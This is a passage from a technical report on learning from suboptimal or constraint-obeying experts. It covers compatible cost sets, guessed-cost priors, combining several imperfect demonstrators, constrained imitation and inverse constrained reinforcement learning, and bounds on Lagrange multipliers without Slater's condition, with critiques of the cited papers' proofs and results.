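A second linear program is a simpler remedy for the first's poor choice among tied policies. Once the first has found $\alpha^*$, the second minimises the sum of the cost differences while keeping each at or below $\alpha^*$. No other policy can do better than its solution on one basis cost without doing worse on another, since such a policy would meet the same limits with a lower sum. For the careless expert, who always goes fast and steers back half the time, the first program can return any policy that always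 goes fast and steers back at least that often, while the second returns the one that always steers back. The plain sum weights the basis costs equally, so the designer is again choosing weights, but they only affect the choice among policies that already satisfy the guarantee.

*Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) instead changes the objective by adding a reward based on the uncertainty of a transition model trained on the demonstrations. The best policy under the new objective therefore differs from the expert's. The claim that this change will lead to better performance than the expert's is a conjecture.

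### Many costs fit the same behaviour

A learner could also try to improve on a bad expert by working out what the expert was trying to achieve. But even a perfect expert's behaviour is compatible with a huge number of costs. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, use a formula for all of them, which in terms of normalised costs is

$$c(s,a)=\zeta(s,a)+\frac{u(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,u(s')}{1-\gamma}.$$

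Here $u$ can be any function of the state, and $\zeta$ can be any non-negative function that is zero for the actions the expert takes. In the dual program, $u$ is the value function and $\zeta$ is the slack. If the expert takes one fixed action in each state, $u$ has $|S|$ free values and $\zeta$ has $|S|(|A|-1)$. Together they have as many free values as the cost function, so the recordings do not determine any entry of the cost exactly.

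The term with $u$ is especially hard to detect because, by the flow constraints, it adds the same constant to every policy's expected cost. Suppose the toy car's cost function also adds 1 each time the driver steers back and 0.1 for each step that stays on the grass, and subtracts 0.09 for each fast step. These three terms cancel exactly in expectation for every driver, although they seem to penalise steering back ten times as heavily as staying on the grass. If the car left the road on 20% of fast steps instead of 10%, they would not cancel and would penalise speed.

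Costs that are equivalent in one environment can therefore lead to different policies in another. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose choosing the average of these policies. They show that planning with the average, or centroid, of a bounded set of compatible rewards produces this policy, and they estimate the centroid from recordings alone.

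When the expert is suboptimal, the linear program's multipliers can be even less informative about the expert's aims. Anna behaves very differently from the hesitant driver, but her recordings lead to the same multipliers.

### Adding a prior guess

Prior knowledge can narrow the choice. *Imitation learning with a value-based prior* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) uses a rough decision process as an imperfect model of the demonstrator's behaviour, so that the learner needs fewer demonstrations. Junca and Leiva instead start from a guess $c_0$ at the cost and penalize departures from it. They write $\alpha$ for the weight of this penalty, which is unrelated to the best achievable gap $\alpha^*$. This report again writes $\kappa$ for the weight.

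To allow for a suboptimal expert, they relax the requirement of zero slack and minimise the expert's average slack together with the distance from the guess:

$$\min_{c\in C,\;u}\ \kappa\|c-c_0\|_2^2+\langle\mu_{\pi_E},\ell\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad\ell(s,a)\ge0\ \text{ for every }s,a.$$

Junca and Leiva proved that at the solution $c_A$, the average slack equals the expert's shortfall under $c_A$, and that the apprentice policy is optimal for $c_A$. The method thus looks for a cost that is close to the guess and under which the expert is nearly optimal.

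In their experiments, however, the class contains every cost between −1 and 1. This includes constant costs, which make every policy optimal. A cost with no slack therefore always exists, and only the guess keeps the method from choosing a cost that explains nothing.

The effect of $\kappa$ is easiest to see when the learned cost stays strictly between −1 and 1. Setting the gradient with respect to the cost to zero gives

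$$c_A=c_0+\frac{\mu_{\pi_A}-\mu_{\pi_E}}{2\kappa}.$$

Substituting this into the objective shows that the apprentice minimises

$$\langle\mu,c_0\rangle+\frac{1}{4\kappa}\|\mu-\mu_{\pi_E}\|_2^2.$$

It optimises the guessed cost but pays a charge for behaving differently from the expert.

Suppose the guess for the courier weighs time and risk equally. The motorway and the back road then cost 0.5 each, and the ring road costs 0.3. The expert splits trips equally between the motorway and the back road, while the apprentice takes the ring road with probability $0.267\kappa$, which reaches 1 at $\kappa=3.75$. At $\kappa=0.1$, the apprentice takes the ring road on only 2.7% of trips, even if the guess is right. For every positive $\kappa$ below 3.75, the learned cost is 0.433 for all three routes, which is one of the constant costs. If roadworks raised the ring road's true cost to 0.9, the average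 cost of a trip would be 0.107 higher for an apprentice with $\kappa=1$ than for the expert.

Junca and Leiva solve the problem by stochastic mirror descent, with a simulator and random samples from the expert's occupancy measure. Their theorem gives the number of iterations that brings the expected saddle-point residual below $\varepsilon$ as the larger of

$$\frac{\kappa^2|S|^3|A|^2}{\varepsilon^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{|S||A|\log(|S||A|)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

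leaving out constants. The power of $|A|$ in the first expression is too low. In each iteration, the algorithm picks one state-action pair at random and multiplies its part of the penalty's gradient by $|S||A|$. The square of this estimate can reach $16\kappa^2|S|^2|A|^2$, but the proof counts $|S||A|$ only once. With the correction, the first expression becomes $\kappa^2|S|^3|A|^3/\varepsilon^2$.

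### The inventory and grid experiments

Junca and Leiva's main test used a shop that can stock up to 15 units and faces random demand averaging 10 units per period. Each unit costs 3 to order and 0.5 to hold, and sells for 15. The optimal policy restocks to 14 units. The expert acted as if ordering cost 5 and holding cost 8, so it kept much less stock. The guessed values were 4 for ordering, 2 for holding and 14 for the selling price.

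With $\kappa=0.1$, the learned policy matched the optimal one except at the five highest stock levels, where it ordered one or two units. The recovered costs were 3.4, 2.3 and 14.1. The ordering cost and the price moved towards their true values, but the holding cost moved further away.

It is unclear how much of this success comes from the method's objective. By a standard marginal-cost calculation, a shop that relied on the guess alone would restock to 12 units, and the expert stocked less than that. The learned policy therefore stocks more than either the guess or the expert's behavior would suggest. Approximation error may have contributed, since Junca and Leiva ran 10,000 iterations and the corrected theorem guarantees a residual below 0.1 only after about 12 billion.

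A second test supports the same conclusion. Junca and Leiva kept the bad expert, used the true cost as the guess, and varied $\kappa$ from 0 to 0.5. As expected, the learned cost came closer to the true cost as $\kappa$ increased, but the learned policy hardly changed and beat the expert throughout the range. An exact solution at $\kappa=0$ would copy the expert, so the guess cannot explain an improvement there.

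To test wrong guesses, they used an optimal expert and random errors of up to 100% in each of the three cost parameters. With $\kappa$ fixed at 0.1, the learned cost moved further from the true cost as the errors grew. They measured only the error in the cost, so this test does not show how much worse the policy became. It also does not show what happens when both the guess and the expert are bad, although the first run combined a moderately wrong guess with a bad expert.

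Junca and Leiva also compared their class of all bounded costs with the convex class that Kamoutsi and colleagues use, with ordering, holding and sales as the basis costs. Both versions ran without a guess, on recordings of an optimal expert. The convex class converged faster. The two classes gave about equally good policies in small problems, but the larger class gave better ones with more states, which they attribute to its greater flexibility in absorbing random errors. Both versions used Junca and Leiva's algorithm, so the comparison is weak evidence of how Kamoutsi and colleagues' algorithm would perform.

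Junca and Leiva tested a suboptimal expert, which they made by stopping a solver early. The test used a grid where each obstacle cost 1, each goal cost −1, and wind disturbed 20% of moves. Their guess at the cost correctly marked a random half of the obstacles and half of the goals and was zero everywhere else. With a larger $\kappa$, the main obstacles were clearer in the learned cost. When $\kappa$ was too large, the learned cost could miss obstacles that were absent from the guess and rarely appeared in the demonstrations. At $\kappa=0.001$ and $0.005$, the policy was almost the same as with no guess. The guess contained no false obstacles, so the experiment did not test the effect of wrong information. Junca and Leiva leave open how to choose $\kappa$.

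### Several imperfect demonstrators

When recordings come from people of different skill, one approach is to separate the good recordings from the bad and learn mainly from the good ones. Another is to use the bad ones as evidence about the cost. If a driver is known to be at most $\varepsilon_k$ worse than optimal, every cost under which that driver would be worse than this can be ruled out:

$$\rho_c(\pi_k)-\min_\pi\rho_c(\pi)\le\varepsilon_k.$$

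Suppose one toy driver always goes slowly and is within 0.05 of the optimum, and another always goes fast, always steers back and is within 0.02. If the weights sum to one, the first bound means the weight on slow driving is at most 0.122, and the second means it is at least 0.058. Together, the bounds show that an off-road step is between 7.2 and 16.3 times as bad as a slow one, even though neither driver has to be optimal.

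Poiani and colleagues studied this idea with one optimal expert and several suboptimal ones. Suboptimal experts are most informative when they behave very differently from the optimal expert but perform almost as well, because their recordings then show that some actions the optimal expert avoids are not much worse. An expert who copies the optimal one adds no information. The learner needs more data to estimate the set of compatible costs than it would with a single expert, because it has more policies to estimate.

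*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* removes the optimal expert. It keeps every reward that satisfies all the demonstrators' bounds, so each new demonstrator can only shrink the set. Under any remaining reward, the truly optimal policy falls short by at most

$$\|\mu-\mu^*\|_1+\varepsilon,$$

where $\mu^*$ is its occupancy measure, $\mu$ is any mixture of the demonstrators' occupancy measures, and $\varepsilon$ is the corresponding average of their bounds. The mixture itself falls short by at most $\varepsilon$, and switching from it to the optimal policy changes the expected reward by at most the distance between the two, since rewards lie between 0 and 1.

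This bound is useful only if some mixture of demonstrators is close to optimal. A second theorem covers demonstrators who are all poor but have different strengths. It requires every substantially wrong reward to violate at least one demonstrator's bound.

The experiments used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that could serve as shortcuts. In one series, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to an optimal demonstrator who knew all 20. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, and no two knew the same one. The comparison method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, tends to give a high reward to whatever the demonstrators do often, even when it is a mistake. The table shows how far the truly optimal policy falls short under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps.

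| Demonstrators | Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Combined bounds | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Combined bounds | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second series is more striking because no demonstrator was close to optimal. Adding recordings barely helped the maximum-entropy method, while the combined bounds recovered a reward under which the truly optimal policy was nearly the best.

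A language-model test used the same design. Five demonstrators each used one of five arithmetic tools correctly and made errors with the others. A model with 1.5 billion parameters learned from their examples to score answers. It scored the correct answer higher than one with at most one error 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

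Constant rewards are a problem here too, since they satisfy every bound. The method therefore picks the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be worse, such as a random policy or, for a language model, the model before fine-tuning.

A bound that is too low can rule out the true reward, while one that is too high rules out very little. When nobody knows how good the demonstrators are, the paper suggests starting with loose bounds and tightening them gradually, while checking performance on separate data and how badly the learned reward violates the constraints.

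## Experts who obey limits on known or hidden costs

An expert can look suboptimal because it is obeying a limit. The toy driver may go slowly on 48% of road steps only because a designer has capped the off-road share at 0.045. Such an expert solves an ordinary constrained Markov decision process, minimising a cost $c$ while keeping another cost $d$ below a limit, so its problem is constrained as well as the learner's. The right method depends on whether the learner knows $d$ but not $c$, knows $c$ but not $d$, or knows $c$ and only needs to do no worse than the expert on everything else.

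### Known limited cost, unknown objective

Shao, Varakantham and Cheng (2024), in *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner whose sensors record $d$, such as a vehicle's battery use. The learner knows neither the expert's objective nor the limit, so it uses the expert's own average as the limit:

$$\min_\pi\Big[\max_D\big(\langle\mu_\pi,\log D\rangle+\langle\mu_{\pi_E},\log(1-D)\rangle\big)-\beta H(\pi)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\rho_d(\pi)\le\rho_d(\pi_E).$$

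The inner maximum is GAIL's classifier objective, and $H$ is the policy's causal entropy. If the learner matched the expert's occupancy measure exactly, the constraint would be redundant. In practice the match is approximate, and the classifier objective doesn't weight unsafe steps more heavily than others.

The basic method adds $\lambda(\rho_d(\pi)-\rho_d(\pi_E))$ to the objective, so the policy's cost at each step becomes $\log D(s,a)+\lambda\,d(s,a)$. In each round, the program runs the policy for 2,000 steps, updates the classifier, takes a trust region step on the combined cost, and changes the multiplier by

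$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\eta\,\big(\hat\rho_d(\pi)-\hat\rho_d(\pi_E)\big).$$

The price of $d$ rises as long as the learner exceeds the expert's average and falls otherwise.

The meta-gradient variant updates $\lambda$ a second time, using a held-out 30% of each batch. This second update reduces the average of $(A(s,a)-\lambda\,d(s,a))^2$, where the advantage $A$ measures how much better the action is, according to the classifier, than the policy's usual choice. In the experiments, $d$ is 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, so the best $\lambda$ equals the average advantage of the unsafe steps, and the penalty cancels that advantage on average. The formula does not include the expert's cost, so only the ordinary update depends on the limit.

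The alternating-gradient variant has no multiplier. If the learner's average cost is above the expert's, the next policy step only reduces $d$. Otherwise it only improves the imitation.

Shao and colleagues tested the methods on six Safety Gym tasks, in which robots reach goals or press buttons among hazards, and on six MuJoCo tasks with limits on speed or on the force of movements. The learner had ten recordings per task. The experts themselves averaged between 45 and 653 unsafe steps per episode. The table summarises results over the twelve tasks. The fourth method in the table is an earlier one that needs a cost limit in advance, which Shao and colleagues set at 90% of the lowest cost in any recording.

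| Method | Tasks above the expert's average cost | Largest excess, in unsafe steps per episode | Average return, % of expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 7 | 393 | 57 |
| IQ-Learn | 3 | 417 | 9 |
| GAIL | 12 | 392 | 83 |
| GAIL with a preset limit | 8 | 13 | 70 |
| Multiplier | 7 | 11 | 73 |
| Meta-gradient | 6 | 13 | 75 |
| Alternating gradient | 5 | 5 | 65 |

GAIL broke the limit in every task. On the simulated half-cheetah, it earned 95% of the expert's return but took about 940 unsafe steps per episode, compared with the expert's 548. The three new methods greatly reduced the largest excess over the limit, but each still exceeded the expert's average in five to seven tasks.

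Shao and colleagues conclude that the meta-gradient variant strikes the best balance, relying partly on a combined score that does not match its published formula. For GAIL on the half-cheetah, the formula gives 0.09, but the paper reports −5.91. On the table's separate measures, the meta-gradient variant earned the most reward of the three new methods, and the alternating variant broke the limit least often.

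### Average limits and stricter ones

All these methods limit the average cost across episodes. *Techniques to learn constraints from demonstrations* (Gaurav, 2025) distinguishes this expected constraint from a hard constraint, which every episode must satisfy, and a probabilistic constraint, which limits the chance that an episode's total cost exceeds a threshold. Limiting the average only weakly constrains single episodes. In one Safety Gym task, the expert averaged 51.1 unsafe steps per episode. By Markov's inequality, a learner with the same average could take more than 102 unsafe steps in almost half of its episodes.

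The policy may also break the average limit during training. If the multiplier starts near zero, the policy can exceed the limit until the multiplier has grown large enough. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, describe this lag as a common weakness of primal-dual methods, which restrict the policy too little while the multiplier is small and too much once it has grown. Their method adds an immediate correction to the policy step, scaled to how sharply the limited cost changes with the policy. The correction shortened violations in their tests, but it starts only after the policy has broken the limit.

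*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) handles limits on individual states and actions by alternating one imitation step with several safety steps. Each safety step moves the network's actions towards the nearest permitted ones. In a simulated car race, this reduced the share of episodes with a violation from 15% to 1% without increasing lap times. A weighted penalty, at its best weight, left about six times as many episodes with violations as this method. Cao and Borrelli prove that, under conditions on the safety steps, the network eventually satisfies the limits on the training states, but their proof does not cover new states.

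### Known objective, hidden limit

A person who asks a household robot to clear the table can state the task but may forget to add that the plates must stay whole. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, use this example to motivate inverse constrained reinforcement learning. The learner knows the objective $c$ and assumes that the expert solves

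$$\min_\pi\rho_c(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\rho_d(\pi)\le q,$$

where it knows neither $d$ nor $q$. It searches a class $\mathcal D$ of candidates for $d$.

An early method, presented in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019), assumes that trajectories become exponentially more likely as their reward increases. Forbidding a state that the expert never visited removes all trajectories through it and makes the remaining ones, including the expert's recorded trajectories, more likely. The algorithm repeatedly adds the constraint that most increases the likelihood of the recorded trajectories. According to *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), the aim is to find the smallest set of constraints that best explains the recordings, but doing so exactly is intractable,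 so programs use greedy searches like this one.

Kim and colleagues write the problem as a game. In terms of costs, it is

$$\max_{d\in\mathcal D,\ \lambda\ge0}\Big(\min_\pi\rho_{c+\lambda d}(\pi)-\rho_{c+\lambda d}(\pi_E)\Big).$$

The bracket is the negative of the expert's shortfall under $c+\lambda d$, so the program looks for a hidden cost and a price under which the expert is as close to optimal as possible. Each round of the algorithm has two steps:

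1. Find the best policy for $c$ that keeps the current candidate cost at or below the expert's level.
2. Choose the next candidate so that all the policies found so far exceed the expert on it by as much as possible.

The first step finds shortcuts that the expert did not take, and the second raises their cost. Kim and colleagues proved that at least one candidate produces a policy that does no worse than the expert on $c$ and whose true hidden cost exceeds the expert's by at most the second step's average regret. The guarantee applies to expected cost and holds even if the expert is suboptimal. The theorem does not identify the right candidate, so the program picks one using separate validation data.

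Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, build the hidden cost from multipliers. Apart from an optional margin, their program is

$$\min_\pi\ \rho_c(\pi)-\beta H(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\rho_{c_i}(\pi)\le\rho_{c_i}(\pi_E),\quad i=1,\dots,k.$$

The update rule requires the learner's cost to be no higher than the expert's on each basis cost, although the paper prints this inequality the other way round. The multiplier $\lambda_i$ rises when the learner exceeds the expert on basis cost $i$, and the learned hidden cost is $\sum_i\lambda_ic_i$. For complicated tasks, a neural network also learns the basis costs.

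The tests used five simulated robots, most of which could get more reward by moving in a forbidden direction. With the entropy weight $\beta$ at 0.0001, the ant, the half-cheetah and the walker never broke the constraint in tests. The swimmer broke it on 0.2% of steps, and a robot balancing a pendulum on 11%. Without pre-training of the network that supplies the basis costs, these two rates were 22% and 23%. The rates understate the failures because each test run stops at its first violation. For example, the rate would be 11% if every run broke the constraint at its ninth step. The true constraints here are hard, but the method enforces them only through a penalty, so it cannot guarantee that every episode will be safe.

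A single task often provides too little evidence to identify a constraint. Kim and colleagues recorded an ant-like robot on ten routes through a maze whose walls it could cross at a cost. The constraint learned from one route included false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks, because the learner treated everything the expert had not done as forbidden. With data from all ten routes, it recovered the real walls approximately. Their theorem guarantees exact recovery only when there are as many distinct optimal experts as state-action pairs and the limit constrains each expert.

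### A limit or a price

Even with more recordings from one environment, we cannot always tell whether the expert obeys a limit or dislikes what the limit restricts. The recordings of the toy driver with the 0.045 limit could equally come from a driver with no limit who thinks an off-road step is 12.1 times as bad as a slow one. At that ratio, which is the optimal multiplier for the limit, going fast on 52% of road steps is as good as always going fast or always going slowly.

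The two explanations lead to different behaviour when the environment changes. If rain raises the chance of leaving the road from 10% to 20% per fast step, the driver with the limit still keeps the off-road share at 0.045 by going fast on 26% of road steps. For the driver with the penalty, the ratio at which going fast and going slowly are equally good falls to 6.6. This driver's ratio of 12.1 is now above that threshold, so the driver always goes slowly.

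Knowing the limit is not enough to identify the objective either. In an example from *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an agent with two actions may choose the second at most 3/4 of the time, and the expert does so exactly that often. The expert is assumed to maximise reward plus entropy, weighted equally. Without the limit, its behaviour would mean that the second action's reward is higher by exactly $\log3$, or about 1.1. With the limit, any larger difference also fits, because the expert would choose the second action more often if it could. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that inferring the objective and the constraint together can greatly increase the ambiguity.

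Researchers have tried several ways around the problem. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) adds recordings of unwanted behaviour and trains a cost model to recognise it. The learner needs no reward or cost labels and no practice in the environment, but the limit again applies to expected cost. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses the two-step loop to learn a function that lets a controller rule out unsafe actions at every step, though its protection depends on the accuracy of the learned constraint.

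*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) finds safe policies without identifying the hidden cost. If several experts respect the same average limits, so does any mixture of them. A learner can therefore safely pursue a new objective if its expected basis costs equal those of some mixture. Without further assumptions, no larger set of policies is guaranteed to be safe. Kim and colleagues object that such a learner only repeats old behaviour and may do badly on a new task. With a single expert, the learner has to match that expert's expected basis costs exactly.

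### Known objective, with the expert's costs as limits

A learner that only needs a good policy does not have to find the hidden limit. It can minimise the known cost $c_0$ while doing no worse than the expert under every other cost in a class $C$:

$$\min_\pi\ \rho_{c_0}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\rho_c(\pi)\le\rho_c(\pi_E)\ \text{ for all }c\in C.$$

For the convex class this is a linear program with $k$ cost constraints. It is the same as Baert and colleagues' program without the entropy term, but here the multipliers are used only to find the policy. The expert satisfies every constraint, so the solution is at least as good as the expert on $c_0$. Kim and colleagues made their experts suboptimal by adding random noise to the experts' actions. The learner outperformed these experts on the known objective and was just as safe, with safety again averaged over episodes.

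Suppose the courier's expert always takes the ring road, which adds 0.2 units of time and has a risk of 0.4, and the known cost is a toll of 1 on that road. Any mixture of the motorway and the back road takes more time or carries more risk than the ring road. The only policy that meets the constraints is therefore to copy the expert and pay the toll.

### Multipliers without spare room

Primal-dual methods usually need to know in advance how large the multipliers can get. The standard bound, which came to 12.1 for the designer's limit on the toy car, relies on Slater's condition, that some policy $\bar\pi$ meets every limit with room to spare. Let $\xi>0$ be that spare room and $p^*$ the lowest permitted value of $\rho_{c_0}$. Because the Lagrangian has no duality gap, the optimal multipliers satisfy

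$$p^*=\min_\pi\Big[\rho_{c_0}(\pi)+\sum_i\lambda_i\big(\rho_{c_i}(\pi)-\rho_{c_i}(\pi_E)\big)\Big]\le\rho_{c_0}(\bar\pi)-\xi\sum_i\lambda_i,$$

and therefore

$$\sum_i\lambda_i\le\frac{\rho_{c_0}(\bar\pi)-p^*}{\xi}.$$

*Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) uses this bound for tasks of fixed length, and *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) has a version for undiscounted averages.

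For an apprentice, the largest possible spare room is $-\alpha^*$. This is 0.029 for the hesitant driver, so with costs between −1 and 1, the multipliers sum to at most 2/0.029, or about 69. The bound grows without limit as $\alpha^*$ approaches zero, and $\alpha^*$ is zero if the expert is optimal for some cost in the class.

The multipliers then have no upper bound. Let $w$ be weights for which the expert is optimal. Adding any positive multiple of $w$ to the optimal multipliers does not lower the Lagrangian for any policy and leaves it unchanged for the solution, so the larger multipliers are also optimal. In the courier example, multipliers of 2.5 on both time and risk are enough to keep the courier on the ring road despite the toll, but multipliers of 100 also work. Small optimal multipliers may therefore exist even when the bound is infinite, but an infinite bound does not limit the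 search for them.

If estimation errors make the limits impossible to meet together, a primal-dual method keeps raising the multipliers forever. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) describes a similar risk for learned constraints.

An entropy term can also require unbounded multipliers even when the limits are exact. With an entropy weight of 0.05 and multipliers of 3.5, the courier still takes the other two routes on 0.07% of trips. Higher multipliers reduce this share, but no finite multiplier eliminates it.

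A simple remedy is to relax every limit by a small $\varepsilon$. The expert then meets each limit with $\varepsilon$ to spare, and the bound on the sum of the multipliers is at most $2/\varepsilon$. For the courier, relaxing both limits by 0.01 lowers the expected toll from 1 to 0.95. The bound is 0.05/0.01 = 5, which equals the sum of the multipliers. The drawback is that the learner may exceed the expert by 0.01 on time and on risk.

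*Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) has a similar allowance. Its learner maximises a given reward while keeping its policy within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of the expert's. Copying the expert gives a divergence of zero, which is below the limit. The paper still cautions that such methods are sensitive to the multiplier's initial value.

The spare room also affects how long algorithms take. Belouadah and colleagues assume it is positive and cap the multiplier. For large caps, their bound on the number of updates grows with the seventh power of the cap, so doubling the cap can multiply the bound by 128. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (2023) notes that many primal-dual theorems treat the spare room as a constant and hide it in their bounds. When the spare room is tiny, these regret bounds can grow faster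 than the number of episodes and so guarantee nothing.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) shows how many more episodes learning takes when no violation is allowed. With one limit, $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, learning a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum takes on the order of $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes if the policy may exceed the limit by $\varepsilon$. If its expected cost may not exceed the limit at all, learning takes on the order of $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ episodes, where $\zeta$ is the spare room over a whole episode. That is $1/\xi^2$ times as many for a spare room of $\xi$ per step, or about 1,200 times as many for the hesitant driver's 0.029. With no spare room, the bound is infinite.

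*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for spare room by avoiding multipliers. Before each episode, its algorithm chooses an occupancy measure that satisfies estimated limits, loosened to allow for uncertainty. If the constraint costs come from a fixed distribution, both the regret and the total violation over $T$ episodes grow only as $\sqrt T$, apart from logarithmic factors. The total counts only violations, so cautious episodes cannot offset unsafe ones. Quadrupling the number of episodes roughly halves the average violation, but early episodes can still exceed the limits. An apprentice that estimated the limits from a fixed set of recordings would keep the errors in those estimates however long it trained.

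*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) sets a stricter standard by requiring that, with high probability, the policy's expected cost stay within every limit in every training episode. The realised cost of a single episode can still exceed a limit. The learner must also start with a known policy whose expected costs are strictly below every limit. An apprentice whose limits are the expert's own costs does not have such a policy, since even an exact copy of the expert would only match those limits.
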